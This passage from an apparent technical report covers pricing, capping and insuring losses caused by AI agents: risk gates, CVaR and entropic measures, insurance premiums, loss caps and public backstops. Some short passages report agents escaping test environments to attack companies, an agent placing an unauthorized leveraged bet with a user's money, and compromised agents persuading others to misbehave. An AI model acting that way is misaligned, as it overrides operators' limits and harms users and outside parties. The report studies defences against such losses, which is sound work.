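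The database results also show that when a single action is expensive, a slight increase in the budget can remove most of the gate's protection. At a budget of 6,250, the gate blocked every destructive action and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, it allowed a table to be deleted in 53 percent of runs, and the average loss rose to $947. Without a gate, the average was about $1,075.

In a live test, three models proposed changes to a real database. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clean up old rows. Each model attempted each task five times at each budget. With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the full loss ($1,350 for the table and $700 for the rows) in all 30 runs. This is not surprising, because deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,359. One of the 30 runs included a failed call to the model.

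With a budget of 6,500, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini deleted the table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in only two because it never proposed doing so in the other three. After a refusal, GPT-5.4-mini proposed the most further risky actions on the table task, averaging 2.0, but the fewest on the rows task, averaging 1.2. An operator therefore cannot assume that a budget suited to one model or task will suit another.

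Chen describes the live test as a pilot. Every loss in it was small and fixed in advance, so it provides no evidence about how the gate would handle power-law losses. Each published log also contained only one or two actions that needed a reserve, too few to show the drawback of spreading a failure allowance over a million actions.

### Infinite prices from the entropic measure

Chen uses the entropic risk measure as the standard way of pricing actions:

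ρ(L) = (1/γ) · ln E[e^(γL)], for γ > 0.

A larger γ means more aversion to risk. If γ is 1/$100,000, a coin toss between losing nothing and losing $100,000 has a price of $62,000, compared with an expected loss of $50,000.

For a Pareto loss, the expectation inside the logarithm is

E[e^(γX)] = a·m^a · ∫ e^(γx) · x^(−a−1) dx, with x running from m to infinity.

The exponential eventually grows faster than any power of x shrinks, so the integral is infinite for every tail index and every γ above zero. Even losses with finite variance have an infinite price. If the safe default is harmless, every action with a power-law tail has an infinite toll and the gate blocks it. If the safe default has a power-law tail too, the toll is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Chen's proof that tolls are bounded covers only bounded losses.

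A cap C on the loss makes the price finite, but the cap can then largely determine it. Let P be the chance that an action's loss reaches the cap. Those outcomes alone contribute P·e^(γC) to the expectation, so

ρ(L) ≥ C − ln(1/P)/γ.

For a power law, ln(1/P) grows only like the logarithm of C, so once the cap is high enough, each extra dollar of cap adds almost a dollar to the price. The table gives original calculations for the running example with γ = 1/$100,000. The actions are independent, so the price of a year is a million times the price of one action.

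| Cap on each loss | Expected loss per action | Entropic price per action | Entropic price of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $0.30 | $0.37 | $366,000 |
| $1 million | $0.30 | $3 | $3 million |
| $2 million | $0.30 | $17,000 | $17 billion |
| $5 million | $0.30 | $2.7 million | $2.7 trillion |

The 99 percent quantile of the annual loss is about $515,000 in every row. Raising the cap from $1 million to $2 million affects only losses that occur about once in 1,000 years, yet multiplies the price by more than 5,000. Lowering γ reduces this effect, but the operator would then be choosing its risk aversion to suit the cap. Chen's general results don't depend on the entropic measure, and an operator could use another convex measure that handles heavy tails better.

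### A separate reserve for every action

The guarantee about losses in *Insuring Every Action* does not depend on the entropic measure, but it requires very large reserves over a long horizon. In the main experiments, Chen divides the failure allowance equally among the actions. With a 1 percent allowance and the running example's 1,000,000 actions, each action's reserve may fall short with probability one in 100 million, which again requires about $215,000. Reserves for all the actions total $215 billion, while the 99 percent quantile of the annual loss is about $515,000. A gate with a budget of $515,000 would allow only two actions a year.

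These figures assume that the actions are identical and uncapped. Dividing the allowance unevenly would raise the total. If the operator knew that all the harm came from 10,000 of the actions, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a loss, the reserve for each would still be $215,000, but the total would fall to $2.15 billion. Thin-tailed losses have the same problem to a lesser degree, and with exponential losses of the same mean, the reserves would total about $3.5 billion (original calculations).

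The $215 billion total is too large because it adds the reserves together, as if every action could have its worst loss in the same year. The union bound itself is nearly exact here. It limits the chance that at least one action loses more than $215,000 to 1 percent, and the true chance is 0.995 percent. A very bad year usually contains only one huge loss, so a single shared reserve of $215,000, plus $300,000 for the ordinary losses, is enough for 99 percent confidence. This assumes that losses are independent, but even without that assumption, the Markov bound is $30 million, far below $215 billion.

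A small change to the gate achieves most of this saving. Chen's software records the unused part of each reserve but does not return it to the budget. Suppose instead that it deducted only actual losses and allowed an action only while at least $215,000 remained. As long as no single action lost more than that, the total loss could never exceed the starting budget. By the union bound, this holds with at least 99 percent probability, whatever the dependence between the losses. With independent losses and a budget of about $731,000, the agent would also complete all its actions in about 99 years out of 100. (This is an original result, which assumes that each loss is known before the next action.)

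This solution works less well when losses are discovered late. If losses take a week to appear, about 19,000 actions have unknown outcomes at any time, and separate reserves for them would total about $4 billion. The operator would need a shared reserve instead, and its size would depend on an assumption about how the actions' losses combine.

Such an extreme reserve is also difficult to estimate. Chen suggests conformal prediction, which sets a bound from past cases without assuming a particular distribution. The simplest form, split-conformal prediction, ranks the losses in a separate calibration set and uses one of the highest as the bound. If past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next loss is as likely as any of the n past losses to be the largest, so the chance that it exceeds them all is at most 1/(n + 1). Limiting that chance to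 one in 100 million requires n to be at least 99,999,999. The running example would take 100 years to produce that many actions, and with fewer the method gives no finite bound.

Even with 100 million cases, the reserve would equal the largest loss among them, which varies greatly under a power law. In the running example, it would fall between about $124,000 and $966,000 four times out of five (an original calculation). Fitting a power law requires much less data but loses the main advantage of conformal prediction, that it assumes nothing about the tail. Chen also acknowledges that exchangeability generally fails when the agent's choices depend on the reserves, as they do here, and that the operator would then need an adaptive version of the method.

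### When CVaR reverses its own ranking

A gate evaluates risk repeatedly as the agent learns more, so its assessments should be consistent over time. If plan A will be rated no riskier than plan B later, whatever the agent learns by then, a time-consistent risk measure also rates A no riskier than B now. Chen warns that CVaR can violate this condition when the gate recalculates it at each step.

Suppose an agent is about to move a company's data to a new system, and a vendor offers to take over the whole risk for $10,500. The offer stays open throughout the move. Partway through, the agent will learn which of two equally likely problems it faces. The first costs $10,000 for certain, while the second has a 5 percent chance of costing $20,000 and otherwise costs nothing. The table shows the 90 percent CVaR, calculated for this report.

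| When the operator decides | CVaR of going ahead | CVaR of accepting the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent knows the problem | $12,500 | $10,500 |
| After finding the first problem | $10,000 | $10,500 |
| After finding the second problem | $10,000 | $10,500 |

At the start, the operator prefers the vendor's offer, but after either discovery it would rather go ahead alone. The preference reverses because CVaR averages a different set of outcomes at each point. At the start, the $20,000 loss makes up 2.5 percentage points of the worst 10 percent of outcomes, and the certain $10,000 loss makes up the other 7.5. After the agent finds the second problem, the $20,000 loss makes up only half of the worst 10 percent, and outcomes with no loss make up the rest.

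A nested measure avoids this by calculating the CVaR at each possible later point, then taking the CVaR of those results. Both later figures here are $10,000, so the nested CVaR at the start is also $10,000, and the operator would decline the offer at every point. The nested figure is lower than the ordinary CVaR in this example, but it can become much higher over many stages. For independent losses, it is the sum of the CVaRs of the stages, as these original calculations for the running example show.

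| How often the operator applies CVaR | Nested 99% CVaR of the annual loss |
|---|---|
| Once a year | $946,000 |
| Monthly | $1.8 million |
| Daily | $4.9 million |
| At every action | $30 million |

Nesting raises the risk estimate even more when each stage reveals more about a single large loss. If the first stage shows whether the loss will be among the worst 1 percent, the nested CVaR averages the worst 1 percent of those cases, or the worst one in 10,000 outcomes overall. For a Pareto loss with an index of 1.5, the nested CVaR is about 22 times the ordinary 99 percent CVaR.

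The entropic measure does not have this drawback, because calculating it stage by stage gives the same answer as calculating it all at once. This is a strong reason to use it for bounded losses. For uncapped losses with a tail index between 1 and 2, nested CVaR is at least finite, although the operator has to accept its caution.

The operator can also avoid reversals by fixing the threshold t in the CVaR minimization formula at the start instead of choosing a new one at each stage. The formula then depends only on an expected value. With t = $10,500 in the example, going ahead scores $12,875 at the start, $10,500 after the first problem and $15,250 after the second, while the vendor's offer always scores $10,500. An operator who accepts the offer therefore never has a reason to regret it (original calculations). This method requires the gate to track losses so far, since they determine how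 close the total is to the threshold.

### Pricing and reviewing actions from logs

Xu and colleagues use logs of an agent's actions both to set insurance premiums and to decide when a person should step in. They score each action on how reversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when it occurs, and how clearly the log would tie a loss to the agent. Fixed rules combine these scores with the customer's assets and the insurance terms to produce an expected claim. The premium is

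(1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × 95 percent CVaR of the claim,

where θ is a proportional charge and λ determines how much the customer pays for tail risk.

Xu and colleagues first tested the method on five sets of 5,000 simulated tasks. A flat price for everyone using the same product was wrong by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing from the logs reduced the average error to $569. Much of this improvement follows from the design of the simulation, which generated each log by adding noise to the true probability of failure. When they used the scores to predict failures in 5,000 real coding logs, the scores ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

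More accurate premiums do not prevent losses, so Xu and colleagues applied their cost-based rule for human review to reduce them. On 1,000 real coding logs, the rule required review of 18.8 percent of tasks and cut the 95 percent CVaR by 72 percent, to about $3,100 per task. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same CVaR but reviewed 51.3 percent of tasks. A simple rule that required review whenever an agent used a dangerous type of tool covered 25.7 percent of tasks and left a CVaR of about $5,000.

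The logs record real actions, but Xu and colleagues assigned the losses by rule and assumed how much of each loss a review would prevent, so the 72 percent reduction partly reflects those assumptions. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the labels but does not confirm the dollar amounts. Each label is an expected claim, which already averages over how expensive a failure might be. The CVaR therefore reflects differences between risky and safer tasks but not the possibility that one failure costs far more than expected, which is the main concern with heavy tails.

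The simulations show why premiums need a charge for tail risk. Premiums covered claims and administrative costs in 1.7 percent of periods under a simpler formula, 23.8 percent with λ = 0.3, and 79.8 percent with λ = 1, but fewer customers bought insurance with λ = 1. The simulated losses appear to follow lognormal distributions, which have finite variance, and the theorem on how much data an insurer needs assumes that claims are bounded.

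If losses followed a power law, the charge for tail risk would be very sensitive to the tail index. For a single harmful event in the running example, the formula with θ = 5 percent and λ = 0.3 gives a premium of about $980. If the tail index were 1.2, the premium would be about $2,800, and at 1 or less it would be infinite (original calculations for insurance without a policy limit). In practice, a policy limit on each claim keeps the premium finite.

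## Capping losses and covering what remains

Estimating a heavy tail takes years of data, and some ways of pricing one give an infinite answer. An operator can avoid part of this difficulty by enforcing a cap on every loss, which makes all the measures in the earlier sections finite. Their values can then depend mostly on the cap. Somebody still has to pay for the harm that no cap covers.

### The objection that real losses are bounded

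The world contains a finite amount of money, so every real loss has a maximum and every real variance is finite. But a finite variance only helps an operator who knows roughly how large it is. For a power law with a tail index a below 2 and a cap C on each loss, the variance grows like C^(2 − a). The table gives original calculations for one harmful event with a minimum loss of $100, counting any loss above the cap as equal to the cap.

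| Cap on each loss | Mean, a = 1.5 | Standard deviation, a = 1.5 | Mean, a = 0.8 | Standard deviation, a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $280 | $540 | $856 | $1,860 |
| $100,000 | $294 | $1,070 | $1,590 | $7,990 |
| $1 million | $298 | $1,970 | $2,750 | $32,300 |
| $100 million | $300 | $6,300 | $7,520 | $514,000 |
| None | $300 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At a = 1.5, raising the cap from $1 million to $100 million barely changes the mean but more than triples the standard deviation. At a = 0.8, the same increase nearly triples the mean.

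Past losses are almost no help in choosing between those two caps. In the running example, a loss above $1 million happens about once in 1,000 years, so the agent's log would look the same under either cap in nearly every year. Yet an operator who sets the annual budget at the mean plus three standard deviations would get $487,000 with the lower cap and $900,000 with the higher one, so a variance budget for this agent depends mainly on the cap. The 99 percent quantile of the annual loss is about $515,000 in both cases (original calculations).

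A low cap does make strong guarantees possible. Bernstein's inequality applies to a total S of independent losses that never exceed C. If v is the sum of their mean squares, then

P(S ≥ E[S] + t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2v + 2Ct/3)).

With a cap of $10,000 per event, this guarantees that the running example's annual loss stays below $356,000 with 99 percent probability. With a cap of $1 million the figure is $3.4 million, and with $100 million it is $307 million (original calculations). The last figure is higher than the $30 million bound that Markov's inequality gives from the mean alone, so a cap that high adds nothing to the guarantee.

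### Controls that cap a loss

A spending limit caps direct losses if the bank or payment system enforces it and the agent cannot change it. The limit has to cover the whole day or year as well as each payment, because small losses add up.

Narrow permissions cap the direct loss at the value of what the agent can reach, including anything it could obtain under attack. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) points out that an attacker can activate dormant permissions and find ways to gain more. An operator who calculates the cap from everyday use will therefore underestimate it.

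Backups cap a loss only when they restore everything that matters. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, a backup of the list does not undo the disclosure.

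Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery when other people had kept working after the agent's mistake. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions kept those edits if they were in a separate paragraph, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. In Git, a system for tracking changes to code, the documented method for undoing a commit failed to restore a merge that was in progress. These were small tests on artificial files, but they show why an operator should rehearse a recovery before relying on it to cap losses.

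Delaying an action gives people time to cancel it, but a delay alone does not cap losses. In the earlier model of spreading errors, damage doubles every hour and people take 58 minutes on average to notice a mistake. If the operator holds every action for two hours before it takes effect, people will cancel about seven in eight mistakes before they do any damage. The chance of noticing a mistake in the next minute is always the same in this model, so the mistakes that survive the delay cause losses with the same tail index as before, but only an eighth as often (an original calculation). The delay becomes a cap if somebody always checks the total value of the waiting actions against a limit before releasing them.

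### Controls that only make losses rarer

Human review, monitoring and automated filters usually stop some fraction of harmful actions, and partial recovery reduces each loss by some fraction. Like the backups and refunds discussed earlier, these controls do not change the tail index unless they work better for large losses. The table compares these controls with a cap in the running example (original calculations).

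| Control | Expected annual loss | 99% quantile | 99% CVaR | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300,000 | $515,000 | $946,000 | infinite |
| Review stops half of all harmful events | $150,000 | $286,000 | $557,000 | infinite |
| The operator recovers half of every loss | $150,000 | $258,000 | $473,000 | infinite |
| Each loss capped at $50,000 | $291,000 | $378,000 | $396,000 | finite |

The cap reduces expected loss by only 3 percent, but it gives the lowest CVaR. An operator with a budget set on mean loss would therefore choose review or recovery, while one who most fears a ruinous year would choose the cap. Most operators would want to combine the cap with review or recovery.

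Nagaraj and Lee simulated the same three kinds of control on an agent whose harms include rare, irreversible catastrophes. Review reduced catastrophic harm in proportion to the share of harmful actions it stopped. Reversibility had no effect on catastrophic harm, because catastrophic actions by definition couldn't be undone. Prevention, which removes the agent's ability to take those actions, reduced catastrophic harm to zero.

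In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, more review and recovery brought the 99 percent quantile of the loss per session below a limit of $2,500, but the 99 percent CVaR stayed above it. Even with the most review, about 0.066 percent of sessions still ended in a catastrophe that typically cost $80,000. By this report's calculation, those sessions alone add about $5,280 to the CVaR (0.00066 × $80,000 / 0.01). Nagaraj and Lee note that this rate would mean roughly 660 irreversible events at a million sessions a year.

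They generalize this into a test that an operator can apply before building anything. If a loss of at least θ occurs with probability q, and review and recovery cannot reduce q, then

CVaR at level p ≥ θ · min(1, q/(1 − p)).

In their example, θ is $50,000, q is about 0.59 percent and p is 99 percent, so CVaR is at least $29,700. No amount of review could bring it within the $2,500 limit.

The test depends on its assumption about review, which is reasonable for a deletion that finishes before anyone sees it but too pessimistic for a large payment that waits for approval. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, review stops some catastrophes for a single agent but none for a whole fleet. They describe all their parameters as illustrative, so the simulations show how each control works but not how much it would help a real agent.

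Nagaraj and Lee also simulated how capping losses affects the entropic measure, which is infinite for uncapped heavy-tailed losses. For lognormal losses, their estimate of the measure jumped between 14 and 90 as they enlarged the sample. After they capped the losses, the estimate settled at 2.72.

### Harm that no technical cap bounds

A payment limit does not restrict what an agent writes, reveals or does to other people's systems. If it discloses medical records, the cost depends on how many people sue and what courts award. A business can lose contracts because of false statements about it, as Wolf River Electric alleges in its suit against Google. Advice that contributes to an injury or death creates liability that the operator's permissions do not limit. An operator's contract may limit what its customers can claim, but it does not bind people who never signed it.

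Agents can also attack outside systems. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. Those incidents caused no reported damage, but losses from a similar attack would depend on the victim's systems, which the operator doesn't control and can't value in advance.

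Many of the tools agents can use could cause these harms. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 agent tools from 20 servers and provisionally placed 115 of them (21 percent) in the least reversible of five classes, which includes any tool that deliberately sends content to outsiders. One of the two researchers then rated 148 of the tools again with AI assistance. This moved 67 tools to a less reversible class and only six to a more reversible one, often because the two ratings were based on different assumptions about who might see the result.

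An operator can still make disclosures rarer. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs through a guard that, once an agent has read data, asks for approval before it sends anything to an unapproved destination. The guard would have paused all 29 of the attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A person could still approve a harmful action, so the guard doesn't cap the loss from a disclosure.

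The remaining option is to deny the agent access to sensitive data. An agent that never sees medical records cannot disclose them, so limits on reading data matter as much as limits on spending.

### Limits on the whole exceedance curve

Industrial safety regulators have long had to limit harms with no obvious maximum. One of their tools is the FN diagram, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N, usually on logarithmic scales. In TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, two lines divide the diagram into three regions. Risks above the upper line are intolerable, and risks below the lower line are broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between the lines as far as is reasonably practicable. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, operators of Britain's most hazardous sites demonstrate in a safety report that they have done so.

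Countries draw these lines differently. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts often draw a line of slope −1 through this single point, so that an accident ten times larger must be ten times rarer. The Netherlands long used a steeper line for hazardous sites, with slope −2, under which accidents killing N or more people should occur at most 0.001/N² times a year. This allows accidents that kill ten or more people once in 100,000 years and accidents that kill 100 or more once in 10 million years.

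An operator can do the same with money. Suppose the operator applies the British frequency of once in 5,000 years to any single loss above $1 million and considers lines of both slopes through that point. The table compares these lines with the running example (original calculations).

| Size of a single loss | Running example | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10,000 | once a year | once in 50 years | twice a year |
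| Above $100,000 | once in 32 years | once in 500 years | once in 50 years |
| Above $1 million | once in 1,000 years | once in 5,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| Above $10 million | once in 32,000 years | once in 50,000 years | once in 500,000 years |
| Above $100 million | once in 1 million years | once in 500,000 years | once in 50 million years |

The agent exceeds the slope −1 limit for losses up to $25 million and meets it above that, because the agent's tail is steeper than the limit. It meets the slope −2 limit for losses up to $40,000 and exceeds it above that. Capping each loss at $40,000 would bring the agent within the slope −2 limit at every size shown. To meet the slope −1 limit, the operator would have to make losses above $10,000 fifty times rarer or cap losses at $10,000.

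A limit line also restricts the tail index. If losses above x are allowed at most k/x^s times a year, an agent exactly on the line has a tail index of s. A line of slope −1 therefore permits an infinite mean, and a line of slope −2 permits an infinite variance. Ruling out both requires a line steeper than −2 or a cap on losses.

The infinite mean can matter very little in practice. On the slope −1 line in the table, k is $200, so each tenfold range of loss sizes adds only $200 × ln 10, or about $460 a year, to the expected loss. The eight tenfold ranges between $10,000 and $1 trillion together add about $3,700 a year (original calculations). A low line of slope −1 can therefore be a stricter budget than a high line of slope −2. TÜV Rheinland notes that a steeper slope expresses greater aversion to large accidents, which is as much a value judgement as a technical one.

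These limits work like limits on several quantiles, but they cover every loss size. They have the same weakness, because nobody can verify from a log that a loss happens less than once in 5,000 years. Engineers at chemical plants estimate such frequencies by analysing how valves, pumps and alarms fail. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a language model, so for now an operator can demonstrate compliance for the largest, rarest losses mainly by enforcing a cap.

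### Failures that agents share

A cap on each agent's loss does not cap the total when many agents fail together. Xu and colleagues' formula from an earlier section gives the variance that remains in a large pool of insured agents when a shared failure has probability q:

variance of the average claim → q(1 − q)·(E[claim with the failure] − E[claim without it])².

Suppose q is 1 percent a year, and each agent's expected claim is $6,000 in an ordinary year and $200,000 in a year with the failure. The limit is then 0.01 × 0.99 × $194,000², or a standard deviation of about $19,300 per agent. The table shows how quickly a pool approaches this limit if the claims are otherwise independent, with a standard deviation of $50,000 each (original calculations).

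| Agents in the pool | Standard deviation per agent, no shared failure | Standard deviation per agent, with shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $15,800 | $25,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $19,900 |
| 1,000 | $1,600 | $19,400 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $19,300 |

Pooling more than 100 agents brings almost no further benefit. An insurer with 1,000 such policies expects claims of $7.9 million a year but would face about $200 million in a year when the failure occurs. Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer needs limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop as well as accurate pricing.

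Nagaraj and Lee found the same pattern in simulation. A single agent needed $2,245 of capital to cover 99 percent of outcomes. In a fleet of 256, each agent needed $153 if the agents were independent and $782 if they all shared a model. The size of the gap depends on the assumed parameters.

Failures can also spread from agent to agent. If each failure triggers η others on average, and η is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − η) failures in total. If η is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of a uniform fleet, splitting the agents into k isolated groups divides η by k. A fleet with η = 1.5 is unstable, but two isolated halves have η = 0.75 each, so an initial failure leads to four failures on average, including the first. Isolation helps only if it cuts every route between groups. Groups that cannot exchange files may still read each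 other's messages, and a compromised agent can use a message to persuade another to misbehave.

Using several different models reduces shared failures but may not eliminate them. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents running on different models can still fail together if they defer to one another more under stress.

### Escrow and collateral

The operator cannot cap every loss, so contracts have to settle who pays for the rest. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) introduces the Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source protocol for payments to agents. For ordinary work such as writing a report, the fee stays in escrow until somebody verifies the result. If the agent handles the user's money, its provider must also post collateral, and an underwriter can agree to reimburse the user in return for a premium. *RAILS* (2026), a related design for clearing agent transactions, lists the ways such a job can end: the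 provider receives the fee, the user gets a refund, the provider loses its collateral, or the underwriter pays a claim.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes an agent that is told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but makes an unauthorized leveraged bet and loses everything. Escrow would return only the fee. Collateral of $10,000 would cover the whole loss, but a provider running 1,000 such jobs at once would need to set aside $10 million. A leveraged bet can also lose more than the original sum.

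Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research, who worked on the standard, told Lichtenberg that it makes user protection "deterministic, not probabilistic". That is true for losses up to the amount of the collateral. For larger losses, the user depends on the underwriter being able to pay, and an underwriter that has misjudged a heavy tail may be unable to. The standard leaves others to estimate losses, and its designers acknowledge that pricing the risk is the real bottleneck. It protects the parties to a transaction but not outsiders whom the agent harms.

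### Insurance limits and exclusions

Insurers protect themselves from heavy-tailed losses by limiting what they pay. According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover, since specialist AI insurers estimate the companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, said that cover on that scale does not exist.

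Whether $50 million of cover for each event is enough for a deployer depends on the tail index. In the running example, a single loss exceeds $50 million about once in 350,000 years, and the expected loss above the limit is $283 a year. With a tail index of 0.8, a loss exceeds the limit once in 36 years and the expected excess is infinite. The insurer's expected cost rises from $300,000 to $6.5 million a year (original calculations). The limit makes the insurer's risk finite, but the insurer still needs to know the tail index to set the premium.

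Exclusions remove AI losses from a policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for agents. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests. The insurance broker Marsh objects that exclusions will make cover less certain and cause more disputes. Hindustan Times reports that Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

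Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to clarify their policies instead. Reuters explains that these policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorized access, but an agent can expose data using access the company deliberately gave it. Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for systemic events, in which one model causes losses at many companies.

That last kind of exclusion is reasonable, because a shared failure could bankrupt an insurer and leave all its customers without cover. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding shared risks that are currently uninsurable, including failures of model providers. But each deployer must then bear a loss that it cannot prevent and that will hit its competitors and suppliers at the same time.

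### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and public backstops

Trout and colleagues believe that insurers could provide cover in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate enough. For society-wide disasters, they propose other arrangements, including a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. If the developers of the most advanced models formed one, its members would understand the technology, and they would have a reason to insist on precautions because each would pay for the others' carelessness. But the mutual would have few members, and their products would be similar. If ten developers shared losses equally, a $10 billion loss would cost each $1 billion, and a flaw common to all their models could produce ten such losses at once. If losses have an infinite mean, the pooling theorem implies that sharing them could leave every member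 worse off.

A catastrophe bond transfers risk to investors, who put up money in advance, collect interest, and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. They can't lose more than they put in, so they need to estimate the chance of the disaster but not the size of the losses beyond that amount. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* objects that insurance and bond markets rely on records of similar past events, which barely exist for AI, so even the chance is hard to estimate. If the annual chance of paying out on a $1 billion bond could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent, the expected payout is between $1 million and $30 million a year, and cautious investors will charge for the higher figure. The bond doesn't cover losses above its face value.

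A public backstop uses the government's ability to borrow and tax to pay for losses that would ruin private insurers. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes a staged, layered federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. In a layered scheme, private insurance pays first and public money is available only for losses above a high threshold. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) makes a similar case for federal reinsurance of cyber risk. It argues that a property insurer can balance homes in Ohio against homes in Florida, but a cyber attack can hit companies of every size, location and industry at once.

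The strongest reason to arrange a backstop in advance is that insurers can withdraw cover after a catastrophe, which adds to the economic damage. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers withdrew in the same way.

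The main objection to a backstop is that it weakens the incentive to prevent the losses it covers. A developer that knows the government will pay for everything above $1 billion gains little from a precaution that only prevents larger losses. FDD says its cyber proposal would put taxpayers at no risk, but any such promise depends on recovering the money from the industry afterwards, which may be impossible if the disaster has bankrupted it. A government could reduce the problem by charging for the guarantee and offering it only to companies that enforce caps and keep their agents isolated from one another. Insurers have used similar safety conditions before, and they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.
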